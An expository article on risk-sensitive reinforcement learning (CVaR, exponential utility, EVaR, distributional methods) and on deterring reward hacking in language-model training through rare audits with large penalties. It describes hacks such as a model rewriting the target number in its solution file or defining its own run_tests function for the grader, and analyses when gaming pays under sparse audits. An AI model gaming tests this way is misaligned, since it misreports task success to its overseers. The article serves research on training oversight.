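# Risk-sensitive objectives and rare, severe penalties in reinforcement learning

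## Rare audits, large penalties and learning from samples

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule assigns a numerical reward to its behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make well-scored behaviour more likely. The rule by which the program chooses its actions is its policy. In modern systems, the policy is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable parameters. A rollout is one attempt at the task sampled from the current policy, such as a complete game or a language model's answer to a question. The total reward of a rollout is its return. After each batch of rollouts, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make actions that did better than some baseline more likely and those that did worse less likely. The difference between a rollout's return and the baseline is its advantage, which determines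 the direction and size of the adjustment.

Reinforcement learning usually aims to maximize average return. This objective is risk-neutral, since a sure return of 0.5 counts as much as a coin flip between 0 and 1. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight. Two common choices are conditional value-at-risk, which averages only the worst fraction of outcomes, and exponential utility, which gives low returns extra weight. Whether either one helps with a rare, severe penalty depends on what goes wrong when an agent maximizes average return.

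Penalties are rare in training when thorough checks take too many resources to run on every rollout. A language model that learns to write code usually gets its reward from a simple automatic test, and it can learn to pass the test without solving the problem. This is called gaming, or a hack. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two cases. In an arithmetic puzzle, the model rewrites the target number in its own solution file so that the supplied test passes. In a set of programming problems, the model defines a function called run_tests, which the grader then executes. A fuller check, called an audit, would expose these hacks, but the trainer runs it on only some rollouts. When an audit finds a violation, the trainer subtracts a penalty from the return.

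### A fine of 50, one time in a hundred

Suppose honest work returns 0 and gaming returns 1 when it isn't caught. An audit catches a gamed rollout with probability p = 1%, and the penalty L is 50, so a caught rollout returns -49. The expected penalty is pL = 0.5, so gaming returns 1 - 0.5 = 0.5 on average.

Gaming has the higher average return here, so it is the optimal policy for a learner that maximises average return. Honest work would have the higher average only if the penalty rose above 100 at this audit rate, or the audit rate rose above 2% at this penalty.

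The trainer's temptation is to leave the audits rare and raise the fine. The economic case for doing so comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker treats an offence as an ordinary choice under uncertainty. If Y is the gain from the offence, f the punishment and p the probability of conviction, the offender compares the alternatives with

expected utility = p U(Y - f) + (1 - p) U(Y),

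where U turns money into satisfaction. For a risk-neutral offender U is a straight line and the expression collapses to Y - pf. Only the product matters. Halve the probability, double the fine, and deterrence stays where it was. Police and courts cost money, though, and the cost rises with the probability of conviction. Becker concludes that if offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least by pushing p arbitrarily close to zero and raising f to match.

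The argument carries over readily to training, where an audit takes computing time or expert labour, a larger penalty requires no extra resources, and a policy cannot go bankrupt. In the running example, a 1% audit with a penalty of 50, a 10% audit with a penalty of 5 and a 50% audit with a penalty of 1 all leave gaming an average return of 0.5. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, call such a set of pairs an equal-expected-penalty line and report that language models in training did not respond equally to the pairs along it.

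Becker knew that the equality holds only if offenders are neutral toward risk. If they dislike risk, a percentage increase in the fine deters more than the same percentage increase in the probability of punishment, and if they like risk, the reverse is true. People with experience of the courts commonly held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. Becker inferred from this that offenders like risk, at least over the range of punishments they face.

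The same observation has another possible explanation. In Becker's model, an offender weighs the probability of conviction, p, and the severity of the punishment, f. The offender doesn't need perfect knowledge, but p must enter the choice with roughly its proper weight. A learner that has only its own past experience to go on may not give p that weight.

### What people do with rare events they have to discover

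Psychologists have studied this for over twenty years by giving people the same gamble in two forms. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa three gambling problems each, from a set of six. Half of the students read a description of the outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, each linked to a payoff distribution, and could click to sample outcomes for as long as they liked before making one choice for real money.

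In the problem closest to an audit, people chose between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The sure loss is slightly better on average (-3 against -3.2). Among those who read the odds, 64% chose the sure loss, compared with only 28% of those who learned by sampling. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points. In every problem, the difference was in the direction expected if people who learn by sampling underweight rare events, giving them less weight than their probability warrants. People who read descriptions tend to overweight them.

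This happened mostly because small samples tend to contain too few rare events, and the students stopped after a median of only 15 draws, split between two buttons. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a distribution where the critical event has probability 0.1. The expected count is two, but 392 of the people will see the event once or never, while only 323 will see it three times or more. In the experiment, the rare event appeared less often than its probability implied in 78% of samples. This affected the students' choices. All twelve who saw the loss of 32 less often than expected went on to risk it, compared with six of the thirteen who saw it at least as often as expected.

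Sample size only partly explained the students' choices. When the experimenters split each student's draws in half, the later half predicted 75% of the final choices and the earlier half 59%. Recent draws influenced choices more than earlier ones, and they seldom include a rare event.

Even when people know the odds, a little experience can lead them to neglect a rare loss. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* describes an experiment in which participants could read the odds and chose between a sure loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, which have the same average. At first they split almost evenly, but after five rounds of seeing the results, they chose the gamble 65% of the time. Erev also notes that most samples of size k miss an event of probability p whenever (1 - p)^k is above one half. This is true of samples of up to 13 when p is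 5%, and of up to 68 when p is 1%, as in the running example.

Rare, severe punishment also deters people less than frequent, mild punishment in direct comparisons. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity* (Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel, Lee and colleagues, 2023), 94 participants clicked on two planets for points, and clicking on one of them sometimes led to an attack. For one group, the attack came with 10% probability and took 40% of their points; for the other, it came with 40% probability and took 10%. The group with the rare, severe attack avoided the dangerous planet less. Many participants disliked the attacks as much as the others did but never worked out which of their actions caused them. This problem is somewhat different from seeing too few samples, and a training algorithm avoids it when the penalty is applied to the return of the rollout that incurred it. The 2023 review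 *Humans as intuitive classifiers* concludes that gentle punishment with high probability tends to work better, although studies of one-shot, fully described gambles make severe, improbable punishment look attractive.

These results also bear on Becker's inference. If people ignored rare losses because they liked risk, they should also chase rare gains. They don't. In another of the 2004 problems the gamble was a 10% chance of winning 32 against a sure 3, and the gamble was the better bet. Only 20% of the sampling group took it. Underweighting covers both cases, and a taste for risk covers only the first. (It does not follow that criminals are the same as students clicking buttons.)

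### Language-model agents

A language model can face the same kind of task when its prompt includes the results of its earlier choices. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, gave two small 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 100 rounds of choice between two options. After each round, they told the model what it had earned and what it would have earned from the other option. One task has the same structure as the running example, with different numbers. The safe option always gave 0, and the risky one gave 1 with probability 90% and -10 otherwise, which is equivalent to gaming under a 10% chance of audit with a penalty of 11. The risky option loses 0.1 on average. The models chose it in 74% to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and the format of the history, and human participants chose it in 71%.

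A second task reversed the payoffs, so the gamble lost 1 nine times in ten and gained 10 otherwise. The gamble was now worth taking, but the models chose it in only 14% to 49% of rounds. So the models again underweighted the rare outcome rather than favouring gambles in general.

The models' choices matched a simple rule, picking whichever option had the highest payoff in the last round, in 78% to 91% of cases, compared with 67% for humans. The models avoided the risky option right after a loss of 10 but had mostly returned to it one round later. They did this even when every prompt listed the full history, from which they could have computed each option's average payoff.

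This does not hold for all language models. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models on gambles presented either as stated odds or as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to always choosing the option with the higher average payoff in both formats. Ge and colleagues also fitted a parameter that equals 1 when a chooser weights probabilities correctly and exceeds 1 when the chooser underweights small ones. With payoff histories, it was 0.99 or 1.00 for all three models. Conversational models' choices differed greatly between the formats. With payoff histories, the fitted values that departed from 1 were mostly below it, which indicates overweighting of small probabilities, but the fits were too poor to rely much on the exact values. Comparisons between open models suggest that training for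 mathematical reasoning accounts for most of the difference between reasoning and conversational models.

An earlier result also supports this. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) used a card task where each draw brought an immediate reward and occasionally a penalty. The models settled on the good decks sooner than people did and generally reacted more strongly to losses.

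Ge and colleagues showed the model a finished history and asked for one choice, while Horowitz and Plonsky had it choose repeatedly, so the difference in their results might come partly from the format as well as from better models. Taking the two studies together, I still think extreme recency was probably a weakness of small models without reasoning training. More importantly, all three studies kept the models' parameters fixed, so they tested what a trained model does with evidence in its prompt. In reinforcement learning, the evidence changes the parameters, and a training algorithm can weigh a rare penalty well or badly regardless of what the model would have said about it.

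### Three different faults

A learner that averages returns exactly does not underweight rare penalties. Suppose it samples 10,000 gamed rollouts in the running example and pushes the policy in proportion to each return. About 9,900 rollouts push towards gaming with strength 1, and about 100 push away from it with strength 49. The total is 9,900 - 4,900 = 5,000, or 0.5 per rollout, which is the true average. If the penalty rises to 150, the total becomes 9,900 - 14,900 = -5,000, and the learner drifts towards honest work even though 99% of its gamed rollouts earned a positive return.

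Unlike this learner, the students with the buttons made one choice from one small sample. Suppose many learners each see 20 gamed rollouts under the original penalty of 50. About 82% of them see no audit and estimate the value of gaming at 1. Most of the others see one audit and estimate it at -1.5. The average estimate across all learners is exactly 0.5, but those who see no audit overestimate the value and the rest underestimate it. Learners who underestimate an option after one early loss may give up on it for good, which is known as the hot stove effect. A single choice depends only on which option looked better, whereas a proportional update also reflects the size of the loss, so rare large updates can offset many small ones.

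Li and colleagues prove a version of Becker's equality for language-model training. When the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward, the audit scheme affects the expected raw update at a fixed policy only through each gamed response's audit probability times the change in its reward. Adaptive optimisers and limits on step size can break this equality, and two schemes with the same expected update can differ greatly in noise.

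When a policy goes on gaming despite a rare penalty, then, one of three quite different things may have happened.

Li and colleagues' training runs on programming problems used 256 responses per step, about a quarter of which were gamed at the start. If audits caught 1% of the gamed responses, more than half of the steps would contain no caught response, but audits would still catch about 25 over the 40 steps of such a run if gaming stayed at its initial level. If audits caught only one in 10,000, nearly four runs in five would end without a single penalty, and the algorithm would have trained on data in which gaming was never penalized. Reweighting the sample cannot help in that case, because it contains no bad outcome to reweight. More audits, better-aimed audits or information from outside the sample can.

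**The penalty appeared, and the update rule shrank it.** GRPO, a common training method for language models, samples a group of K responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others. In its standard form the advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i - mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the effect of a larger penalty. In a group of 16 gamed responses with one caught, fifteen have reward 1 and one has reward -49. The mean is -2.125 and the standard deviation is 12.5, so the caught response gets an advantage of -3.75 and each of the others gets +0.25. If the penalty is raised to 5,000, the standard deviation grows in proportion and the advantages stay the same. Li and colleagues prove that no advantage can fall below -(K - 1)/√K, which is -3.75 for K = 16, however large the penalty.

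Suppose a group has eight honest responses and eight gamed ones, and each gamed response has a 1% chance of being caught. Without audits, the advantages of the gamed responses add up to about +7.7. With audits and a penalty L of 50, the sum averages about +7.0, and following Becker by raising L without limit barely lowers it further. Without the division by the standard deviation, the sum would average 4 - 0.04L, which turns negative once L passes 100, the point where gaming no longer has a higher expected reward than honesty. So under the standard form of GRPO, no penalty is large enough to turn this group's average update against gaming at a 1% audit rate.

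The effect also occurs when audits are more frequent. Li and colleagues work through an example with a group of four gamed and four failed responses, where audits cover 28% of the responses that pass the initial test and the penalty is scaled up to compensate for the missing audits. The expected sum of the gamed responses' advantages, divided by the group size, is +0.016. Auditing every passing response would make it -0.468. The remedy here is to change the update rule or to audit more often, since more frequent audits still have an effect when larger penalties no longer do.

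**The learner weighs the penalty correctly, but the designer wanted more caution.** In the running example, gaming averages 0.5 and honest work averages 0, so a learner that games is correctly following the risk-neutral objective. If the designer can choose the penalty freely, the simplest fix is to increase it, provided the update rule preserves the increase. But the penalty of 50 may represent real harm, such as the damage when faulty code reaches a customer, and the designer may consider a 1% chance of that damage worse than its effect on the average suggests. In that case the objective is wrong for the purpose, and more data or more accurate averaging will only make the learner game with greater confidence.

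A risk-sensitive objective is designed to address this third fault by giving bad returns more weight than their probability alone would. It cannot help when the sample contains no penalty, and it offsets an update rule that shrinks penalties only if the extra weight remains after the rule is applied.

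## How CVaR and exponential utility weigh a rare penalty

Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, scores a policy by its average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where α is a risk level the designer chooses. At α = 1 the score is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst possible return. The measure comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to choose investments that minimise the CVaR of their losses. The older value-at-risk is the threshold where the worst fraction α of outcomes begins, so it doesn't measure how bad outcomes get beyond that point.

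Take α = 0.05 in the running example. The worst 5% of gamed rollouts consist of the 1% that an audit catches, which return -49, and another 4% that escape and return 1. Their average is (0.01 × -49 + 0.04 × 1) / 0.05 = -9. Honest work still returns 0, so a learner that maximises CVaR works honestly where a risk-neutral learner games. As long as the audit probability p is no larger than α, gaming is worth

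1 - (p/α)L.

This reaches zero at α = pL, which is 0.5 here. Any α below 0.5 makes gaming the worse choice, so the designer doesn't need an extreme setting.

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same number without sorting the outcomes. In the version for returns that Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use, it reads

CVaR_α(R) = max over b of { b - (1/α) E[max(b - R, 0)] }.

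Here b is a trial threshold, and the formula subtracts 1/α times the average shortfall below b. In the running example, only caught rollouts fall short of a threshold between -49 and 1. Raising b by one unit within that range adds 1 to the first term and p/α = 0.2 to the amount subtracted, so the value increases until b reaches 1, where it is 1 - 20 × 0.01 × 50 = -9. Above 1, every rollout falls short, and each further unit adds 20 to the amount subtracted. If p is larger than α, raising b from -49 lowers the value, so the best threshold is the caught return itself.

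CVaR is often defined as the average of all returns at or below the α-quantile. This definition is exact for continuous returns, but it can fail when single values have positive probability, as they do with audits. Only 1% of gamed rollouts return less than 1, so the 5% quantile is 1 and all of them lie at or below it. The definition then gives the plain average of 0.5, with no risk aversion. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) covers such cases, and the formula with the threshold b handles them correctly.

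### Exponential utility

Exponential utility keeps every outcome in the score and gives low returns more weight. It is Becker's expected utility with a particular curve for U, namely U(R) = (1 - exp(-βR))/β, where β is the risk parameter. The curve flattens as returns rise and steepens as they fall, so a loss of 10 hurts more than a gain of 10 helps. To put the result back into units of reward, one asks what sure return would give the same average satisfaction. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, derive the answer:

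-(1/β) log E[exp(-βR)].

This quantity is also called entropic risk. It approaches the mean return as β goes to 0 and the worst possible return as β grows without limit. Some papers use a negative β for risk aversion, but here a positive β always means risk aversion.

For gaming, the formula becomes

1 - (1/β) log(1 - p + p exp(βL)).

With p = 1% and L = 50, gaming is worth about 0.15 at β = 0.02, -0.14 at β = 0.03 and -8.1 at β = 0.1. The learner switches to honest work near β = 0.026. The value drops steeply because the penalty enters through exp(βL), which rises from 2.7 to 148 as βL goes from 1 to 5. Misjudging β by a factor of four can therefore turn a learner that games into one that would give up eight times the gain from gaming to avoid it.

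### The same choice with a larger fine

The CVaR value of gaming, 1 - (p/α)L, equals the average return a risk-neutral learner would get from gaming if the trainer raised the penalty from L to L/α. At α = 0.05, this multiplies the penalty by 20, so a CVaR learner facing a penalty of 50 makes the same choice as a risk-neutral learner facing a penalty of 1,000. Multiplying the audit probability by 20 would have the same effect. A larger penalty can therefore replace CVaR when the learner makes a single choice between always gaming and always working honestly, audits are the only source of bad outcomes, and p is at most α.

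Exponential utility also has an equivalent fine, but the multiplier depends on the size of the penalty. Keeping the gain from gaming at 1, the ordinary learner would need a fine of

(exp(βL) - 1) / (exp(β) - 1)

to behave in the same way. At β = 0.1 that turns a penalty of 50 into about 1,400, which is 28 times as much, and a penalty of 5 into about 6.2, barely more than it was. CVaR charges each unit of shortfall below its threshold at the same rate, whereas exponential utility charges more for each unit than for the one before it.

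Enlarging the fine is a one-line change, but the trainer has to identify the outcomes that deserve it and have a separate term for them in the reward. One reason to use CVaR or exponential utility instead is that they work on the return alone. If faulty code costs a customer 50 and the return includes that cost, both objectives magnify it even if nobody has labelled it as a violation.

The other part concerns tasks with many steps. Rewards in these tasks are added across steps, whereas the exponential of a sum is a product of terms, one per step. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if two reward functions rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then their totals can differ only by a constant and a change of scale. Changing the step rewards therefore cannot reproduce exponential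 utility in general. Skalse and Abate allow an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one path leads to each state and rewards arrive before the end of a branch. One decision followed by a possible audit has that shape. They add that the rewritten reward would require detailed knowledge of the environment and would not work in a different one.

Standard GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a trainer who implemented CVaR by raising the penalty from 50 to 1,000 would gain almost nothing.

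The equivalence also weakens when a policy games only some of the time, as policies in training do. Suppose α = 0.6. Always gaming then has a CVaR of 1 - 0.5/0.6 = 0.17, slightly above the 0 for honest work. But if a policy games one rollout in ten, its tail consists almost entirely of honest zeros, plus the one rollout in a thousand that an audit catches. Its CVaR is -0.08, because the successful gamed rollouts lie outside the tail and don't affect the score. The policy would have to game more than 80% of the time to score above pure honesty, so a learner that starts honest and improves in small steps would stay honest, even though full gaming has a higher CVaR. A risk-neutral learner with a fine of 50/0.6 = 83 would drift into gaming. Exponential utility behaves like the risk-neutral learner here. The average of exp(-βR) over a mixture of gaming and honesty is the weighted average of its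 values for each, so if full gaming is better than honesty, a little gaming is too.

### What fills the tail

Once the audit rate p reaches α, gaming is worth 1 - L under CVaR, and more audits don't lower its value further. With α = 0.05 and a fine of 50, the value falls from -9 at a 1% audit rate to -49 at 5%, and it stays at -49 even if the trainer audits everything. At these higher audit rates, the size of the fine also hardly affects the learner's choice, provided that the fine exceeds the gain. A 5% chance of a fine of 1.01 makes gaming worth -0.01, so the learner gives up an average return of 0.95 to avoid a 5% chance of a return of -0.01.

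Because of this ceiling, a policy can game less without improving its score. Suppose a policy games half of its rollouts and audits catch 20% of the gamed ones. Caught rollouts are then 10% of the total, so the worst 5% all return -49 and CVaR is -49. If the policy cuts its gaming to 30% of rollouts, caught rollouts are still 6% of the total and CVaR is still -49. The score only starts to improve once gaming falls below 25%. With a 1% audit rate, every reduction in gaming would improve the same policy's score. More auditing can therefore make CVaR insensitive to small reductions in gaming when a policy games heavily, which never happens with the ordinary average.

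When audits make up less than a fraction α of outcomes, CVaR also includes the next-worst returns, whatever their cause. For example, an honest but ambitious method might return 1 in 96% of rollouts and fail in the other 4%, returning -4. It averages 0.8 and breaks no rule. Its CVaR at α = 0.05 is (0.04 × -4 + 0.01 × 1) / 0.05 = -3, so a learner maximizing CVaR prefers plain honest work, which returns 0. A larger fine for violations would not affect this method's returns. CVaR is therefore no longer equivalent to a larger fine here, because it also penalizes failures that involve no violation.

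The audit penalty may have no effect on CVaR if unrelated bad luck produces even worse returns. Suppose one rollout in ten crashes and loses 60, whatever the policy does, and audits catch 4% of gamed rollouts, none of which crashed. Gaming adds 1 to the return even in a crash, so an honest crash returns -60 and a gamed crash returns -59. The worst 5% of rollouts are all crashes, so CVaR at that level is -59 for gaming and -60 for honest work, regardless of the penalty of 50 for being caught. The mean returns are -7 for gaming and -6 for honest work, so a risk-neutral learner works honestly while one that maximises CVaR games. Exponential utility gives every outcome some weight and, at β = 0.1, still narrowly favours honest work, at -37.2 compared with -37.5 for gaming.

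Such cases make it important to decide which outcomes to compute CVaR over. If a trainer pools all prompts, the worst 5% of responses may mostly be answers to the hardest questions. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead compute CVaR separately for each prompt and then average across prompts, so that hard prompts don't dominate the tail. Chance still affects which responses to a prompt fall in the tail. Their return also includes a penalty for responses that the tuned model is more likely to produce than the original model was, and this penalty alone can put a harmless response in the tail. They train a small network to predict the threshold b for each prompt and risk level, so their method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula directly.

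A partial remedy is to mix the ordinary average back in. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, place the mixture in one family with CVaR and exponential utility. Every member has the form

max over b of { b + E[u(R - b)] }

and the members differ only in the curve u. For CVaR, u has slope 1/α below zero and is flat above, which is why returns above the threshold earn nothing. For the mixture, the slope above zero is the share of the ordinary average, so better outcomes still count. They suggest that the mixture may be more relevant in practice than the better-known members because it captures the average and the tail together. In the crash example, giving the average more than half of the weight is enough to turn the choice back to honest work. In the original example with α = 0.05, the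 average can have up to about 95% of the weight before gaming becomes attractive again.

### Rare and severe against frequent and mild

Every scheme in the table below has an expected penalty of 0.5, so a risk-neutral learner doesn't distinguish between them, but CVaR and exponential utility do.

| Audit probability | Penalty | Average return | CVaR, α = 0.05 | Exponential utility, β = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
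| 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | -9 | -46.1 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | -9 | -8.1 |
| 2% | 25 | 0.5 | -9 | -1.0 |
| 5% | 10 | 0.5 | -9 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.5 | -4 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.49 |

Under both objectives, gaming has a lower value when the audit carries a 1% chance of a fine of 50 than when it carries a 10% chance of a fine of 5. The values are -9 and -4 for CVaR, and -8.1 and 0.37 for exponential utility. With exponential utility, this difference changes the learner's behavior, so it works honestly under the rare, severe audit and games under the more frequent, milder one.

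The two objectives produce this result in different ways, and CVaR's reason is less general than the single comparison suggests. Becker's equality holds up to an audit rate of 5%, where all four schemes score -9. The value changes only when the audit rate exceeds the tail probability α, because extra audits then add nothing to the penalty in the tail, while the smaller fine still subtracts less. At α = 0.1, the schemes with audit rates of 1% and 10% would both score -4. CVaR therefore gives no extra weight to severity itself, but it works against frequent audits because it ignores any probability of punishment beyond α.

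Under exponential utility, raising the fine always deters gaming more than raising the audit rate by the same proportion. When βL is large, gaming is worth roughly 1 - L + log(1/p)/β, so the fine counts in full while the audit probability enters only through its logarithm. In the top row of the table, halving the audit rate to 0.25% would raise the value of gaming by about 7, and halving the fine would raise it by about 42. This fits Becker's view that severity deters risk-averse people more than probability does. A trainer is therefore more tempted to audit rarely and fine heavily when the learner has exponential utility than when it is risk-neutral. The calculation assumes that the learner knows p exactly, but in practice rarer audits also appear in fewer training batches.

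People, by contrast, seem to respond more to the certainty of a penalty than to its severity, as in the planet game described earlier. If learners trained on samples neglect rare losses as people do, an objective that gives extra weight to severity at least helps correct for that. The correction may be too large or too small, because neither α nor β is based on a measurement of how much the learner underweights audits.

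### Averages under a pessimistic reweighting

Each objective has a second formula, its dual form, that shows how far it shifts the odds. CVaR is the lowest average that anyone could obtain by reweighting the outcomes, subject to a limit on the weights:

CVaR_α(R) = min over w of E[wR], where 0 ≤ w ≤ 1/α and E[w] = 1.

The second condition keeps the reweighted probabilities summing to one. At α = 0.05, no outcome can become more than 20 times as likely. In the running example, the minimum is reached by giving the caught rollouts the full weight of 20, which raises their share from 1% to 20% and makes the average 0.2 × -49 + 0.8 × 1 = -9. Under a 10% audit, a weight of 10 is enough to give the caught rollouts all of the probability. The learner then acts as though an audit were certain, so auditing more often doesn't change the CVaR.

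Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, extended this reading to tasks with many steps. They let an adversary multiply the probability of each transition in the environment, as long as the product of the multipliers along any path is at most 1/α. CVaR is the average outcome against the worst such adversary. By this result, optimizing CVaR is equivalent to guarding against errors within that limit in the learner's model of the environment.

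Suppose the true audit rate is 1% but the learner estimates 0.2% from its experience. At a fine of 50, a risk-neutral learner stops gaming only if its estimated rate is above 2%. For a CVaR learner with α = 0.05, the threshold is only 0.1%, so it works honestly despite the fivefold underestimate. With exponential utility at β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.07%. Both objectives can therefore offset an estimate that is too low, but they would apply the same multiplier to a correct one.

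For exponential utility, the dual form has a price where CVaR has a limit:

-(1/β) log E[exp(-βR)] = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + (1/β) D(Q‖P) }.

P stands for the true probabilities and Q for any alternative. The relative entropy D(Q‖P) is the average under Q of the logarithm of Q/P, and it measures how far Q is from P. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) describes the resulting problem as a game in which one side chooses the policy and the other seeks a bad distribution of outcomes that stays close to the real one. The distribution that attains the minimum multiplies each outcome's probability by exp(-βR) and rescales. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) explains that these weights approach the original probabilities as β approaches 0 and concentrate on the worst outcome as β grows.

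At β = 0.1, exponential utility raises the share of caught rollouts in the running example from 1% to 60%. The average return under those odds is about -29, and the objective adds 20.9 for moving the odds that far, which gives the -8.1 found earlier. A fine of 5 with a 10% audit moves the odds much less, from 10% to just over 15%. CVaR multiplies the weight of a rare worst outcome by the same factor however bad it is, whereas exponential utility raises the weight sharply only when the outcome is far below the rest.

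Neither reweighting gives any weight to an outcome with probability zero. CVaR's dual form multiplies each outcome's probability by at most 1/α, so such an outcome contributes zero. For the entropic form, *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives the standard convention that the relative entropy is infinite whenever Q puts probability on an event that P rules out, so the minimizing Q never does. If the learner's estimate of the audit rate is exactly zero, gaming is worth 1 at every α above zero and every finite β.

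This is the formal reason why reweighting cannot help when a training batch contains no caught rollout, since P is then the collection of outcomes in the batch. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), for example, computes exponential weights over stretches of text in a batch, giving larger losses larger weights. The designer could supply the missing outcome, perhaps by having the learner assume an audit rate of at least 0.2% regardless of what it has seen. At α = 0.05, that floor would be enough to make gaming worth -1. The initial probability of being caught would then come from the designer's knowledge that audits exist, not from the risk measure.

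### Changing the units of reward

Reward has no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change how a risk-neutral learner ranks policies. The ranking under CVaR also stays the same, because the same outcomes make up each policy's worst 5% and their average is multiplied by 10. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change either ranking.

Exponential utility fails the first test. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) proves that multiplying returns by a constant c multiplies the result by c and changes the risk parameter from β to cβ. In the running example with β = 0.02, gaming is worth 0.15, so the learner games. If all rewards are multiplied by 5, so that gaming earns 5 and the fine is 250, the result is 5 times the original value of gaming at β = 0.1, which is 5 × -8.1, or about -40. The learner now works honestly, although only the scale of the rewards has changed.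 A value of β copied from one project to another therefore means little unless the rewards are on the same scale. *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) also argues that β is hard to interpret and doesn't translate into the risk level of CVaR.

In language-model training, GRPO rescales rewards by a different amount for each group of responses. Suppose the trainer divides the rewards by 12.5, the standard deviation in the earlier group of 16, before applying exponential weights. A nominal β of 0.1 then acts like 0.008 on the original scale, and at 0.008 gaming in the running example is worth about 0.39. A larger fine L won't restore the original risk aversion, because the effective β falls as L grows, leaving βL unchanged.

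Entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR, removes the dependence on units. For a risk level α, it is

max over β > 0 of { -(1/β) log E[exp(-βR)] + (1/β) log α },

so the formula selects β itself, and a change of units only changes which β it selects. In dual form, it is the worst average over all distributions whose relative entropy from P is at most log(1/α). Hau and colleagues recommend it over plain entropic risk for this reason and because its level is comparable to CVaR's. EVaR is never higher than CVaR at the same level, but on rare penalties it can be far lower. At α = 0.05 it treats the 1% audit as a 77% audit and values gaming at about -37, where CVaR gives -9. For the 10% audit with a fine of 5, both give -4.

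## Distributional learning and risk over many steps

The calculations so far assumed known probabilities, but a learner has to estimate them. Many learners estimate only each action's average return, which is all a risk-neutral objective needs. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole distribution of returns, so a learner can apply CVaR or another risk measure to it.

In a task with many steps, the learner observes a state at each step, takes an action and receives a reward. The Bellman equation allows it to learn from single steps. The average return after an action equals the average immediate reward plus the average return from the next state onwards. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, take the averages out of this equation:

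Z(x, a) = R(x, a) + γ Z(X′, A′), with equality in distribution.

Z(x, a) is the random return after action a in state x, R is the immediate reward, and X′ and A′ are the next state and action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return is random because the reward, the next state and action, and everything that follows can vary.

Suppose gaming earns 1 immediately and the audit comes one step later. With γ = 1, the later return is 0 with probability 99% and -50 with probability 1%. Adding the immediate reward to each outcome gives total returns of 1 and -49. An ordinary learner would pass back only the average later return, -0.5.

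The return distribution describes randomness in the task, not the learner's uncertainty about the task, so it gives no weight to an audit the learner has never encountered.

### Bins and quantiles

A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution, so each method simplifies it. C51, the algorithm in the 2017 paper, uses 51 fixed returns, evenly spaced from -10 to 10, and a neural network assigns a probability to each. An updated return rarely equals one of these values, so the algorithm splits its probability between the two nearest. For example, a return of 1 is midway between 0.8 and 1.2, so each receives half of its probability.

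*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduces QR-DQN, which learns N estimates of the return for each action and gives each a fixed probability of 1/N. Estimate i is trained to match the quantile of level τ_i = (2i - 1)/(2N), the return that a fraction τ_i of outcomes fall below. With N = 200, which gave the best results in the paper's tuning, the levels are 0.25%, 0.75%, 1.25% and so on.

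To update an estimate θ_i, the learner takes one step in the task and forms a target, which is the reward it received plus γ times a return drawn from its estimates for the next state. It then sets

θ_i ← θ_i + η (τ_i - 1[target < θ_i]),

where η is the step size and the bracket equals 1 if the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise.

If the lowest of the 200 estimates for gaming is currently 0 and η = 0.1, a gamed rollout that escapes returns 1, which is above the estimate, so the estimate rises by 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.00025. A caught rollout returns -49, which is below the estimate, so the estimate falls by 0.1 × 0.9975 = 0.09975, enough to cancel 399 rises. The estimate therefore drifts down to -49 when audits catch more than one gamed rollout in 400, and up to 1 when they catch fewer.

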